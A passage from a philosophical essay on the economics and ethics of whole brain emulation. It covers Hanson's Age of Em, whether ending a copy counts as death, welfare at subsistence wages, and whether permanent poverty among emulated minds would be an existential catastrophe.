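Rents offer no such protection when better workers arrive. Suppose a legislature replaces the contract code that a million copies of the lawyer have memorized. Retraining all of them would take a million times as much study as training one lawyer and copying her. The new copies can pay the full rent, so landlords have no reason to offer the old ones a discount. Hanson expects competition among emulated minds to eliminate less productive workers faster than it does today, and teams in large labor markets to start together and end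 or retire together.

Obsolete hardware causes a similar problem. Suppose wages just cover the cost of running on a new machine, and half of that cost is energy and cooling. A mind on an old machine that uses more than twice as much energy per subjective hour would lose money even if the machine were free. She could copy her state to a newer machine, unless she still owes money on the old one and nobody will lend her more.

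Storing unemployed emulations might take a lot of space. At the 2008 roadmap's lowest estimate, a million copies of one lawyer would take up 600 million terabytes, although copies who separated recently might share most of their data. A creditor in a hurry could save one copy and erase the other 999,999. Whether that would kill anyone depends on what a copy loses when she is erased.

### Is ending one copy a death?

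Hanson compares the end of a spur to a drunken guest forgetting a party. He predicts that emulated minds will see it as losing a part of themselves they chose not to remember. This assumes that "they" are the whole set of copies, who lose only what happened since the last copy was made, so a spur who ends after an hour's work loses only that hour.

The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a related view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his Branch-Line Case, a machine on Earth scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original alive with a heart condition that will kill him within days. The original and the replica are clearly two people, since they can talk to each other and the replica feels nothing when the original pinches himself. Parfit thought that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, so he rejected the seemingly natural conclusion that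 the original's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death.

His reason comes from cases in which one person divides into two. Suppose a machine destroys the lawyer and builds two exact replicas. She can't be the same person as both, since they are different people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Yet her relation to each would have counted as survival if the other hadn't existed. Parfit called this Relation R. *What Matters in Survival* explains that it consists of psychological connections and continuity (memories, intentions and character carrying on) with the right kind of cause, and that, unlike identity, it can branch. *Replication Ethics* (2017), which applies the argument to emulated minds, reports Parfit's conclusion that division isn't nearly as bad as death. It also points out that his duplicates stay in the same world and can still meet the original's friends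 and lovers. A surviving copy on another company's servers might not be able to meet them.

Division supports Hanson's comparison less well than it seems to. Before the lawyer makes a spur, she can anticipate two lives that continue from her present thoughts. An hour later, the spur has thoughts of her own, and nobody will continue from them. The drunken guest differs because the person who wakes up the next morning has the brain that was at the party. The original lawyer, by contrast, would be exactly as she is now if the spur had never run.

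But the same is true of restoring a mind from a backup. Hanson thinks emulated minds could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. If the lawyer's machine fails and a technician restarts her from the latest copy, nobody continues from the thoughts she had after it was saved. Most people who expect to benefit from backups would call this a small loss of memory, so they would need a further reason to call the end of a five-minute spur a death.

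Some people reject both comparisons. The forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* imagines someone who backs up his brain before going rafting on lava and then burns to death. It argues that the man on the raft gains nothing from the restart and that his backup is like life insurance, which helps only those he leaves behind. This position is consistent, but it implies that a crash followed by a restart is as deadly as a crash with no backup.

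The disagreement also divides people who are enthusiastic about emulation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for future revival, reports that Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death. Kenneth Hayworth and others think personal identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch could be acceptable in some circumstances if the memories persist. The disagreement may come partly from Parfit's phrase "the right kind of cause." *Fission and the Fear of Death* (2026) agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters in survival, but argues that he left the required kind of cause too vague, and that this vagueness becomes critical when people branch.

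For Cerullo and Wiley, it doesn't matter whether the copies separated a minute or a decade ago, but on a view like Parfit's or Hayworth's it matters a great deal, and the time that counts is subjective. A copy running at a thousand times human speed experiences almost three years in one calendar day. By the evening she may have a spouse the original has never met and a trade the original can't practice. Saving one of the creditor's million lawyers preserves nearly everything any of them remembers if they separated this morning and have run at human speed. If they separated ten subjective years ago, each of the other 999,999 has a different decade of memories that would be lost.

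It is hard to say when such a loss would become a death. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) observes that people often treat identity as a matter of degree but don't usually think of someone as steadily dying as her brain changes in healthy ways. Hanson leaves open whether the identity of copies fades gradually or in steps. A law that let owners end spurs would still need a cutoff, and any number of hours would be somewhat arbitrary.

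The survival of another copy also matters more on some views of identity than on others. If the spur is a separate person, the other copy's survival may comfort her but doesn't save her. If memories are what count, it saves most of what she was, and the serious loss comes when someone erases the last copy. A stored backup preserves her only if someone eventually runs it. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes the reverse case, in which a climber comes home unharmed and no longer needs the backups he made before the trip. Deleting a backup that has never run interrupts nobody's thoughts and seems harmless while the climber is alive. If he had died on the mountain, deleting the last backup would have removed his only chance of returning.

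Asking the copies wouldn't settle whether each of them dies when it ends, because a million spurs might end each evening without complaint either way. One respondent to the biostasis survey remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would keep expressing enthusiasm simply because it was faithful. Selection for lineages that don't mind losing a copy would strengthen the effect. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures favor groups of related copies who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

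## Would life at subsistence be worth living for an emulated mind?

An emulated lawyer who earns only enough to cover her running cost has no money to spare, but we can't tell much from that about how her days feel. Hunger and cold make human poverty painful, and an emulated mind needn't feel either. Competition could still leave her without leisure or in a job she can't quit.

### Hanson's case for poor but happy minds

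In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concludes that life would seem good to most emulated minds, even though they would work hard for at least half of their waking hours and earn barely enough to exist. He expects most of them to live in beautiful virtual cities, where nobody feels intense hunger, cold, illness or pain, and nobody has to clean or take medicine. He also expects most to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, who love their jobs and have the drive of Olympic medalists and heads of state. Each copy would remember agreeing to the purpose she was made for, which Hanson thinks would make her more grateful to exist than people are today.

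Caplan quotes two further arguments from the book. The first is that poverty wouldn't carry the shame it does in a rich society, since nearly every emulated mind would be poor. The second is that almost all animals and humans in history lived near subsistence, as about a billion people still do. If most of those lives were worth living, lives on equally tight budgets but without hunger or disease should be too.

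Competition would leave emulated minds only the comforts that don't interfere with their work. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raised this objection to Hanson's picture, and the reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right about a view from a window, but less clearly right about friends, who take up time.

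Hanson forecasts that most minds would remember plenty of recent leisure. He also expects most minds at any moment to be short-lived spurs, which makes the forecast less comforting, because many spurs can remember the same leisure. Suppose the lawyer takes a week off and then splits into 1,000 spurs, who each work for 12 hours. Every spur remembers 112 waking hours of vacation and 12 hours of work, so leisure fills 90 percent of the recent waking life she remembers. But the vacation happened only once. Together, the lawyer and her spurs lived through 112 hours of leisure and 12,000 hours of work, so leisure made up less than 1 percent of that time.

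Memories of success would be misleading in the same way. If a firm trains 100 copies and keeps only the best, everyone who works there afterward remembers winning. Hanson also suggests that emulated minds who become depressed or lovesick may be replaced by versions saved before the trouble began, in which case nobody left would remember the misery they went through.

### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued online with Hanson about what Armstrong called Malthusian copying. Armstrong thought it would mean a world with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain.

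Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal and the typical human in history had lives not worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see his own good life as a rare exception and most want people like himself to stay in charge. Armstrong denied this. He said he would gladly accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself if it avoided the Malthusian one. He wanted the future to change in many directions, including more freedom and more fun, and he would have preferred past lives to be better rather than more numerous.

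They also disagreed about death. Hanson granted that any competitive world contains a lot of death, if ending a copy counts, but he thought individuals needn't often feel terror. How they feel would depend on their psychology and how they think about ending.

Hanson's challenge about the past is uncomfortable because, if our ancestors' lives were bad, someone who is glad to be alive may have to ask whether his existence was worth their suffering. Armstrong replied that a moral theory doesn't have to guide choices about the past, provided that it is consistent about the future. That is a fair answer about choices, but past lives are still evidence about future ones. If peasants with nothing to spare mostly had good lives, that is some reason to expect the same of emulated lawyers.

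When someone asked Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he described it as adding trillions of minds with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and said that sounded good. His answer assumes that the emulated minds' lives would be worth living, which Armstrong doubted.

Fewer people may also have lived at subsistence than Hanson assumes. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) warns against treating farming societies as if they had existed forever. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and much of the Eurasian steppe and the Great Plains was still pasture a century and a half ago. Populations that were still filling up empty land may have lived above subsistence. Cold Takes' *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* sets out the argument that natural selection fitted people to life in small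 nomadic bands, and that 10,000 years of farming is too short a time for that to have changed much. If so, a forager at subsistence at least had a way of life that suited her. An emulated lawyer in a virtual office would have the same kind of brain in a much stranger setting, although selection might favor the few people whom that setting suits.

### Docile workers and the threat of pain

Caplan thought Hanson's historical argument would backfire. A middle-class American parent who learns that her child will earn a subsistence wage won't feel better on hearing that almost every animal in history lived at subsistence too. Caplan is right about her reaction, but she is comparing subsistence with the comfortable life her child could have had. She might still think a poor life was better than none.

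In his more serious objection, Caplan predicted that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who never complain and have hardly any personal life. He also asked why employers wouldn't threaten such workers with hunger, exhaustion or pain. In his book, Hanson takes the rarity of such punishment today as a sign that it doesn't motivate people well in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, well enough. Hanson, in a reply that Caplan (2016) quotes, said he had been careful not to claim that emulated minds wouldn't be slaves.

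A month later, Caplan (2016) explained his reasoning. Most humans wouldn't see emulated minds as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. At first, humans would decide whose brains to copy and what the copies woke up to. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to learn how much they could do, then demand that much from all the others under threat of horrible pain. Rebellion would be unlikely because owners would have chosen docile people to copy. Caplan isn't troubled by this future because he doubts that emulations would be conscious and thinks it would make humans very rich.

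In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviews research on the economics of slavery and treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which an owner need not hold together. Owners tended to take full control over galley rowers, miners and cotton pickers. Hanson thinks the threat of pain plausibly raised output on plantations, though it made the slaves worse off. Where a job needed judgment and goodwill, owners more often let slaves make their own decisions and keep some of their earnings. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) calls some of the review's historical claims simply wrong, so its details may be unreliable. Hanson expects most emulated minds to have complex jobs, for which debt would give lenders enough control. But he grants that full control would probably suit a few jobs, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved mind could fill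 all of them.

Supervision would also be expensive. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that a human owner who checked on fast workers once a day would see them only once every three or four of their years. An emulated overseer could keep up, but one for every 20 lawyers would add 5 percent to costs, which would use up a 5 percent margin. A reader of Hanson's review described a cheaper and nastier method, in which an owner punishes one mind harshly during training and then copies her. Every copy would wake up already afraid, and the owner might never need to punish any of them.

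Caplan's two predictions aren't fully consistent. He explains in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them. The more successfully owners select for docility, the less pain they need to inflict, so the future he predicts might contain more dull obedience than torment.

It is also doubtful that owners would want dull obedience. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that none of the dozens of articles on productivity he consulted claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. This is better evidence than Caplan offers. But today's most productive workers can resign, and what makes them productive may not make an owned worker profitable.

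### Endless drudgery

Bostrom describes a future that could be bad even if nobody is cruel. In his "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the minds that compete best do intense, repetitive work without a break, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humans enjoy jokes, love, games, art, conversation and sport for their own sake. The dispositions behind these activities helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they may not help emulated minds compete. Bostrom thinks such a world would have lost most of what gives life value, even if the workers were conscious.

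Useless activities sometimes survive competition because they advertise something useful, as a peacock's tail advertises its health. A lawyer's wit might show clients that she is clever. Bostrom gives several reasons not to rely on this. Many displays in nature evolved to attract mates, which emulated minds don't need because they can reproduce by copying themselves. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give clients better information than a lawyer's jokes do. And some displays, such as destroying one's own property to show off wealth, have no value in themselves.

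The likelihood of this scenario depends on how much rest and play minds need to work well. An ordinary human brain seems to need a fair amount, which makes Hanson's picture of sociable teams in office jobs more likely. But employers can give a mind rest and play once, copy it, and use the copies as spurs, short-lived workers who end before they get bored. Emulated minds might need even less play if engineers learned to modify them.

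### Does wanting to live show that life is good?

Hanson's opponents could accept his prediction that most emulated minds would be glad to exist and still doubt that those minds would have good lives. Even in humans, wanting to go on living is imperfect evidence of a good life. A middle-aged translator who joined the discussion with Armstrong couldn't tell whether the good of the past 56 years outweighed the bad, and saw no reason to create another person to live through the same years. But the translator didn't want to die, having a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and expected death to be unpleasant. Another participant knew several people who thought their lives weren't worth living but stayed alive to make the world better.

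A copy is in the same position as the translator from her first moment. She already has the original's attachments and unfinished plans, so she has reasons to go on living even if nobody had a good reason to create her.

Selection makes a mind's wish to go on living much weaker evidence that its life is good. Suppose that a life is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 95 percent of people with good lives want to go on living, compared with 20 percent of people with bad lives. Someone's wish to go on then raises the chance that their life is good from 50 to 83 percent. Now suppose that lenders have selected, over many rounds of copying, for people who value life even when it is hard, so that 99.9 percent of minds with good lives want to go on, and so do 99 percent of minds with bad ones. The same wish now raises the chance from 50 percent to only 50.2 percent. These figures are illustrative,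 but a wish to live is weak evidence of a good life if people with miserable lives would have it too.

Selection can also favor people who overestimate how good a copy's life would be. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each guess the value of a copy's life at a certain low wage. The true value is −1, slightly worse than not existing, and their guesses vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The average lawyer correctly refuses to be copied, but the most optimistic will typically guess about +2, and her copies could fill the profession. Experience might correct her, since a copy soon finds out what her life is like and can refuse to be copied again. The lineages that keep growing would then be those that don't learn from experience, or that judge a life by something other than how it feels.

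More hopefully, lenders might select people who really enjoy drafting contracts, since such people work longer and make fewer mistakes. *Superintelligence 18* lists considerations of this kind from Bostrom's book, including whether happiness helps people work harder and how much unhappiness now comes from things like injury that emulated minds could avoid. Emulated minds selected for enjoying their work would give the same answer as those selected for clinging to life if asked whether they wanted to go on.

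A better question is whether the lawyer would skip the next hour if the contract got drafted anyway. She could do this by pausing while another copy works. She would rather stay if she enjoys drafting, but would skip the hour if she only wants to be alive and solvent. It would also help to know how many minds choose to stop when stopping is painless and leaves no debt. Hanson expects emulated minds to fear the end of a copy much less than humans fear death, so fear would be a less likely explanation if they chose to continue. But employers could spoil these tests by hiring based on the answers.

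### What counts as a good life

In *Choices*, the chapter of his book on whether the age of emulated minds would be good or bad, Hanson begins by noting that the answer depends on one's criteria. Theories of welfare fall into three main groups, which imply different assessments of the same worker's life.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. For them, the lawyer's wish to live is only evidence about how she feels. They would count the life of Hanson's contented workaholic as good, and also that of Bostrom's drudge if she enjoyed her work, but they would count a frightened slave's life as bad even if she firmly insisted on continuing it.

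On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants, so the lawyer's attitude matters in itself. If she wants only to draft contracts and keep running, and does both, her life is going very well. Many people find this verdict unconvincing because lenders chose her for having wants that cost little to satisfy. Some versions of the theory therefore count only what she would want if she were fully informed. A copy of her could be given a year of leisure and friendship and then asked which life she prefers, but the copy would still have unusual tastes.

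On desire theories, destitution is also worse for the minds that selection favors. A lawyer who values life intensely loses something she badly wants when her money runs out. Hanson's other prediction, that lineages would come to care little about losing a single copy, would reduce this harm. The two attitudes could coexist if each copy wanted her lineage to continue but didn't much mind her own end.

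On an objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and play. Hanson's lawyer has teammates and a successful career, so she does reasonably well. Bostrom's drudge does badly even if she is content, and so does a docile worker with no personal life. But a life can lack good things without containing bad ones, and a theory of what makes life good doesn't automatically explain what makes it bad. A defender of such a list would therefore need a further argument to show that the drudge's life was worse than no life at all.

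Some philosophers try to bring the first two theories closer together by defining pleasure as a sensation that its subject wants to be having. On this definition, a lawyer is enjoying herself if she wants to feel the concentration she is feeling. But a mind can want to stay alive without wanting the sensations it is having, so selecting for minds that want to stay alive needn't produce minds that want their sensations.

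### What surveys of happiness can add

Copying could select emulated minds for valuing life much faster than anything has selected poor humans, so poor humans' answers to surveys might be more informative. The best-known findings compare countries. Slate Star Codex's *The Price Of Glee In China* (2016) discusses the Easterlin paradox, the finding that a country generally doesn't get happier as it gets richer. Easterlin and his colleagues supported it with data from 37 countries over 30 years, including many whose economies grew very rapidly. Statisticians still argue about it, and some graphs show happiness rising steadily with the logarithm of income. Culture also seems to matter a great deal, since Latin American countries tend to be happier than Eastern European countries despite usually being poorer.

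This gives Hanson modest support, since it suggests that how people live can matter more than what they earn. But national averages don't show how the poorest people in a country feel, and a happiness scale doesn't show the point below which a life isn't worth living. Poor humans are also worse off than emulated minds in some ways and better off in others. They suffer from hunger and disease, but many have children, holidays and neighbors their employers didn't choose.

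### Does happiness cost more than suffering?

Competition removes only what uses resources, so it matters how much energy pleasure takes. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, compared computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy with computers designed to do the same for pain. His default guess was that they would be equally efficient, because pleasure and pain use memory, reflection and decision-making to a similar degree.

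Human experience suggests that pain can be stronger than pleasure, but Shulman thought this a misleading guide to designed minds. An animal loses far more offspring through a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating, so evolution would have favored making injury more painful than sex is pleasurable. A designed mind needn't share this imbalance. A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might depend on rarer, more orderly states that take more energy to maintain. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage because the link was useful, and that an artificial mind could do without it.

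Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question of whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient is clear enough to answer. He thinks we would first need to know what counted as a unit of each, just as we would if we were comparing fear and pride. He adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of creating the hardware and software, which might be lower for pain. Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that the two are opposite sides of a single dimension, which would at least make comparison possible. But the dimension might not extend equally far both ways. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* points out that if people mainly seek relief from unmet needs, there may be nothing better than perfect contentment, and so no pleasure as intense as the worst suffering.

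We can set aside much of this dispute for emulated minds, because their brains are copies of human ones. The computer applies the same rules to the same parts of the lawyer's brain whether she is delighted or miserable, so an hour of either takes roughly the same amount of computing. If the computer updated a cell only when a signal arrived, the amount would depend on how active her brain was, but there is no obvious reason why misery should take less computing than delight.

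The effect of her mood on her work matters more. Suppose she costs 100 a day to run and earns 101. If a cheerful mood makes her 2 percent slower, she earns about 99 and can't cover her running cost. If she earned 150, she would hardly notice the loss. If cheerfulness instead made her 2 percent faster, competition would spread it through the profession. Another reader of Shulman's post noted that open competition should leave little room for pure pleasure or pure pain, since it rewards minds that use their resources to reproduce.

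A mind might also work well without suffering. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses whether "gradients of bliss" could motivate an artificial mind, so that it felt better or worse but never bad. Its author remains unsure, and doubts that our robot descendants would bother to arrange this for altruistic reasons. With emulations, employers could partly achieve this by copying people who are already cheerful and productive, which would cost no more than copying anyone else.

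### When the balance would be positive or negative

A simple calculation shows how much the value of a life at subsistence depends on the experience of work. Suppose an hour of leisure adds 3 units of pleasure and sleep adds nothing. The table shows how unpleasant an hour of work can be before the total falls to zero.

| Way of living | Hours of work | Waking hours of leisure | Value of a working hour at which the total is zero |
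|---|---|---|---|
| A full day with some free time | 12 | 4 | −1 |
| A full day after a pay cut | 14 | 2 | −0.43 |
| 1,000 spurs after one shared week off | 12,000 | 112 | −0.03 |

A lawyer who lives whole days can dislike her job somewhat and still have a life worth living, because her leisure can make up for it. In an economy of spurs, leisure is so rare that it can make up only for very slightly unpleasant work, so whether spurs' lives are good on the whole depends almost entirely on how the work feels.

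Falling wages could also leave lives barely worth living. In Hanson's 1994 account, wages may stop falling because almost nobody thinks another copy would be worth making. The originals would then consider the last copies' lives barely better than nothing, and if the originals were too optimistic, those lives could be worse than nothing. But if wages stop falling because minds can't physically run on less, many minds might have accepted an even lower wage. Their lives could be well worth living by their own standards, even though they had no money left over.

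An emulated mind is most likely to have a life well below the threshold of being worth living when someone else decides whether she is copied and whether she may stop running. An owner profits from any copy that earns more than it costs to run, however the copy feels. A free mind can stop if her life becomes bad enough. This should prevent the worst outcomes, but only if she can recognize that her life is bad and is willing to end it. Selection for minds that value life even when it is hard would tend to remove that willingness.

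## When would mass poverty among emulated minds be an existential risk?

A slump that left a million emulated lawyers unable to pay for their hardware would be a disaster for them, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it also ruined the future for almost everyone who might come later. Most economic crises don't do that. Mass poverty could, if it never ended and left the world far worse than it could otherwise have been.

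### Two tests

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by their scope (how many people they affect) and their intensity (how badly they affect each one).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it. A terminal disaster kills them or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for. Bostrom counted even major global recessions as endurable, but he stressed that endurable disasters can be horrible. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the people it persecuted. Similarly, a slump that erased every copy of the lawyer would be terminal for her lineage but endurable for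 the world.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the grid to cover future generations. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with early extinction or with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development." He divided such risks into four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.
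- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed."
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

A civilization that can run trillions of emulated minds would probably be well on its way to technological maturity, so permanent poverty among them would most likely be a flawed realization. Bostrom, citing Hanson's 1994 article, lists undesirable economic competition among machine minds as one way an excellent start could decay.

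Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. Emulated minds therefore belong to humanity, and their replacing biological people wouldn't in itself be an existential catastrophe. A future is "dismally" flawed if it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" flawed if nobody can feasibly fix it. Whether poverty makes a future flawed in both ways depends on whether the poverty is permanent and whether it destroys most of the potential value. The second question requires a moral judgment, as Bostrom acknowledges, and he doesn't specify how little of the potential value a future must achieve to count as dismally flawed.

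| Kind of poverty | Is it permanent? | Does it destroy most of the value? |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis that kills many minds and passes | No | No |
| Endless subsistence, with lives worth living | Yes | Perhaps, depending on how good the alternative was |
| Endless subsistence, with bad lives | Yes | Yes |
| Competition that eliminates consciousness | Probably | Yes, on most theories of value |

### A crisis that passes

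Suppose a slump destroys 99 percent of all emulated minds but leaves the factories and data centers standing. If the survivors can double their numbers every month, the population will recover in less than seven months. The recovery won't bring back anyone who died, and if each copy is a separate person, the slump could kill more people than have ever lived.

Bostrom explains why extinction is in a different category by quoting Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and could last for a billion more if anyone is left to continue it.

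A slump could still be an existential catastrophe if something prevented recovery. Bostrom notes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors wouldn't eventually rebuild. One explanation might be that emulated minds run on hardware that they also maintain, so if both failed together, no emulation could restart the economy. But this isn't very convincing unless the same crisis also ruined biological humans, who built the first emulations without help from any others.

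### Endless subsistence with lives worth living

If poverty lasts forever but most of the poor have good lives, the verdict depends on what else people could have done with the same resources. Let *w* be the value of a year of life at subsistence and *W* the value of a year in a more comfortable world. Let *f* be the fraction of the population that the same resources could support in comfort. If value is simply the sum of welfare, the subsistence world achieves this share of what the comfortable world would have achieved:

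*w* / (*f* × *W*)

Suppose a comfortable life takes twice the resources of a subsistence life and makes each year three times as good. Then *f* is one half, and the subsistence world achieves two thirds of the possible value. That is a huge loss, but not a dismal result in Bostrom's sense. If comfort takes ten times the resources, a comfortable year would have to be more than 100 times as good as a subsistence year for the subsistence world to achieve less than a tenth of the possible value.

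Mass poverty among emulated minds could be an existential risk if lives at subsistence were barely better than nothing, since almost any comfortable life is hundreds of times better than a life with a value close to zero. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether life at subsistence is pleasant or only just worth living. It also depends on the theory of value. Bostrom lists vast numbers of minds "far less happy than they could have been" among his examples of wasted potential, and says that even a future full of happy minds might lack some other crucial ingredient.

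The formula also assumes that all the resources go to poor workers, but in the earlier model of falling wages, half of all output goes to the owners of capital. How the owners use their half could affect the value of the future as much as how the workers live.

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, permanent poverty among emulated minds could count as okay even if it reduced the value of the future by a third. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the rule makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. Forethought's summary of their paper, *Against Maxipok*, argues that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during the coming century. People could then improve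 the long-term future by influencing what gets locked in, even if existential catastrophe was unlikely.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that most lock-ins with predictable effects of this kind would leave less than 10 percent of the attainable value, so they would be existential catastrophes anyway, but granted that there are exceptions. Decent subsistence looks like one of them on the total view, at least if the minds' welfare is well above zero. It could do more damage than any event in history without meeting the definition of an existential catastrophe.

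### Endless subsistence with bad lives

If most of the minds have lives worse than nothing, the sum of welfare is negative, and on the total view the world is worse than an empty one. Whether this is an existential risk then depends only on whether it would be permanent. It might last in a society of owned workers because the owners could monitor everyone and choose docile people to copy, or in a society of free minds because no lineage could stop competing unless the others did too.

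Nobody could be certain that either society would last forever. In *Existential risk and existential hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed a definition that allows for this. It is based on the loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) works out a detailed version, in which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She thinks either 50 or 90 percent would be a reasonable threshold.

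A small chance of reform doesn't prevent mass misery among emulated minds from being a catastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation, painless extinction is worth 0, and endless misery among emulated minds is worth −20. Suppose also that minds who fall into misery have some chance of escaping to a future worth 100. The expected loss from their fall is then more than 90 percent if the chance of escape is below 25 percent, and more than 50 percent if it is below 58 percent.

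Greaves makes the same point with the example of a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of falling. If humanity's potential were the value of the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship would not reduce it, because the best future could still happen. She concludes that this is the wrong way to understand potential.

Her paper is also relevant to when such a catastrophe happens. In one of her cases, a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Intuitively, the catastrophe is the takeover, and discovering later that the regime is permanent would only reveal it. Likewise, the decisive event for emulated minds might be a law that lets owners copy people without their consent. If nobody could ever repeal that law, the catastrophe would already have happened while wages were still high and hardly anyone was poor.

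### Competition that eliminates consciousness

The most extreme case is what Bostrom calls "the mindless outsourcers." It begins with emulated minds who make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate the parts of an emulated brain that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other brains. Parts that follow a common standard can be connected to more other parts, so they earn more and multiply. A mind no longer needs to know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts. Later it rents a module to put its thoughts into words, and finally one that examines its goals and makes its decisions. Minds that insist on doing all this themselves are at an economic disadvantage.

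Poverty makes this outsourcing a necessity. Suppose the lawyer's whole brain costs 100 a day to run, and a rival who rents shared modules can do the same work for 60. Competition pushes the wage down toward 60, so the lawyer has to outsource too or lose her hardware. Each step is a sensible way to save money, but a collection of rented modules might have no experiences, and nobody might notice at any particular step that the experiences had disappeared.

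Bostrom's scenario ends with a society that has more wealth and more intricate structures than ours but no beings whose welfare matters, so nobody is left to be poor. He compares these structures to companies and states, which contain people but don't usually seem to us to have feelings of their own.

Bostrom doesn't claim that separate modules will replace whole minds. An arithmetic module might work only with a language module fitted to it, and both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. Bundles about the size of a human mind would then be the most efficient, and whole minds would stay competitive. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that this is so, since human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't swap parts. Even if the modules did separate, larger combinations of them might be conscious, but we would need a much better theory of consciousness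 to know.

If the experiences did disappear, the loss would probably be permanent, because nobody would be left to miss them. According to an EA Forum entry on dystopia, the inhabitants might even insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living. The entry also notes that this future might not be a catastrophe under ethical views focused on suffering, because a world without experiences contains no suffering.

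### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which minds that care about love, play and art could lose to minds that care only about multiplying. They could become destitute and die out, or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while owning an ever smaller share of the world.

The second outcome needn't make anyone poor. Suppose the minds who value art own the entire economy and live comfortably. Others then multiply until the economy has doubled twenty times, while the art lovers keep what they had. Their share falls to about a millionth, but they live as well as before. Bostrom still calls this a disaster, because the newcomers, "like a ravaging fire," consume space, sunlight and matter that the art lovers could have put to better use.

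Two years earlier, Bostrom had written more cautiously that a relative decline "may or may not" amount to an existential catastrophe, depending on how much potential it wasted. The cautious version seems better, because a shrinking share isn't always a loss. As Bostrom points out, robots without feelings could reduce the share that valuable minds own while increasing the total they own. If the art lovers' share fell from 100 percent to 10 percent of an economy that had become twenty times larger, they would have twice as much as before. Their relative decline would be an existential catastrophe only if they could otherwise have had far more.

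He also doubts that minds who fell behind would be safe. They would depend on courts and governments to protect their property, and the more competitive minds would increasingly control those institutions. The more competitive minds could take the property by force, or influence the law until it favored them. So a group that was at first only poorer than others could end up destitute.

### Dystopias that nobody wants

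A world of poor emulated minds could persist even if all of them would prefer a different one. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts "unrecoverable dystopia" as a type of existential catastrophe, along with extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization. In such a dystopia, civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value." The EA Forum entry explains his three kinds, which differ in how many inhabitants want the dystopia. Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on everyone else, most people want a desired dystopia, and nobody wants an undesired one.

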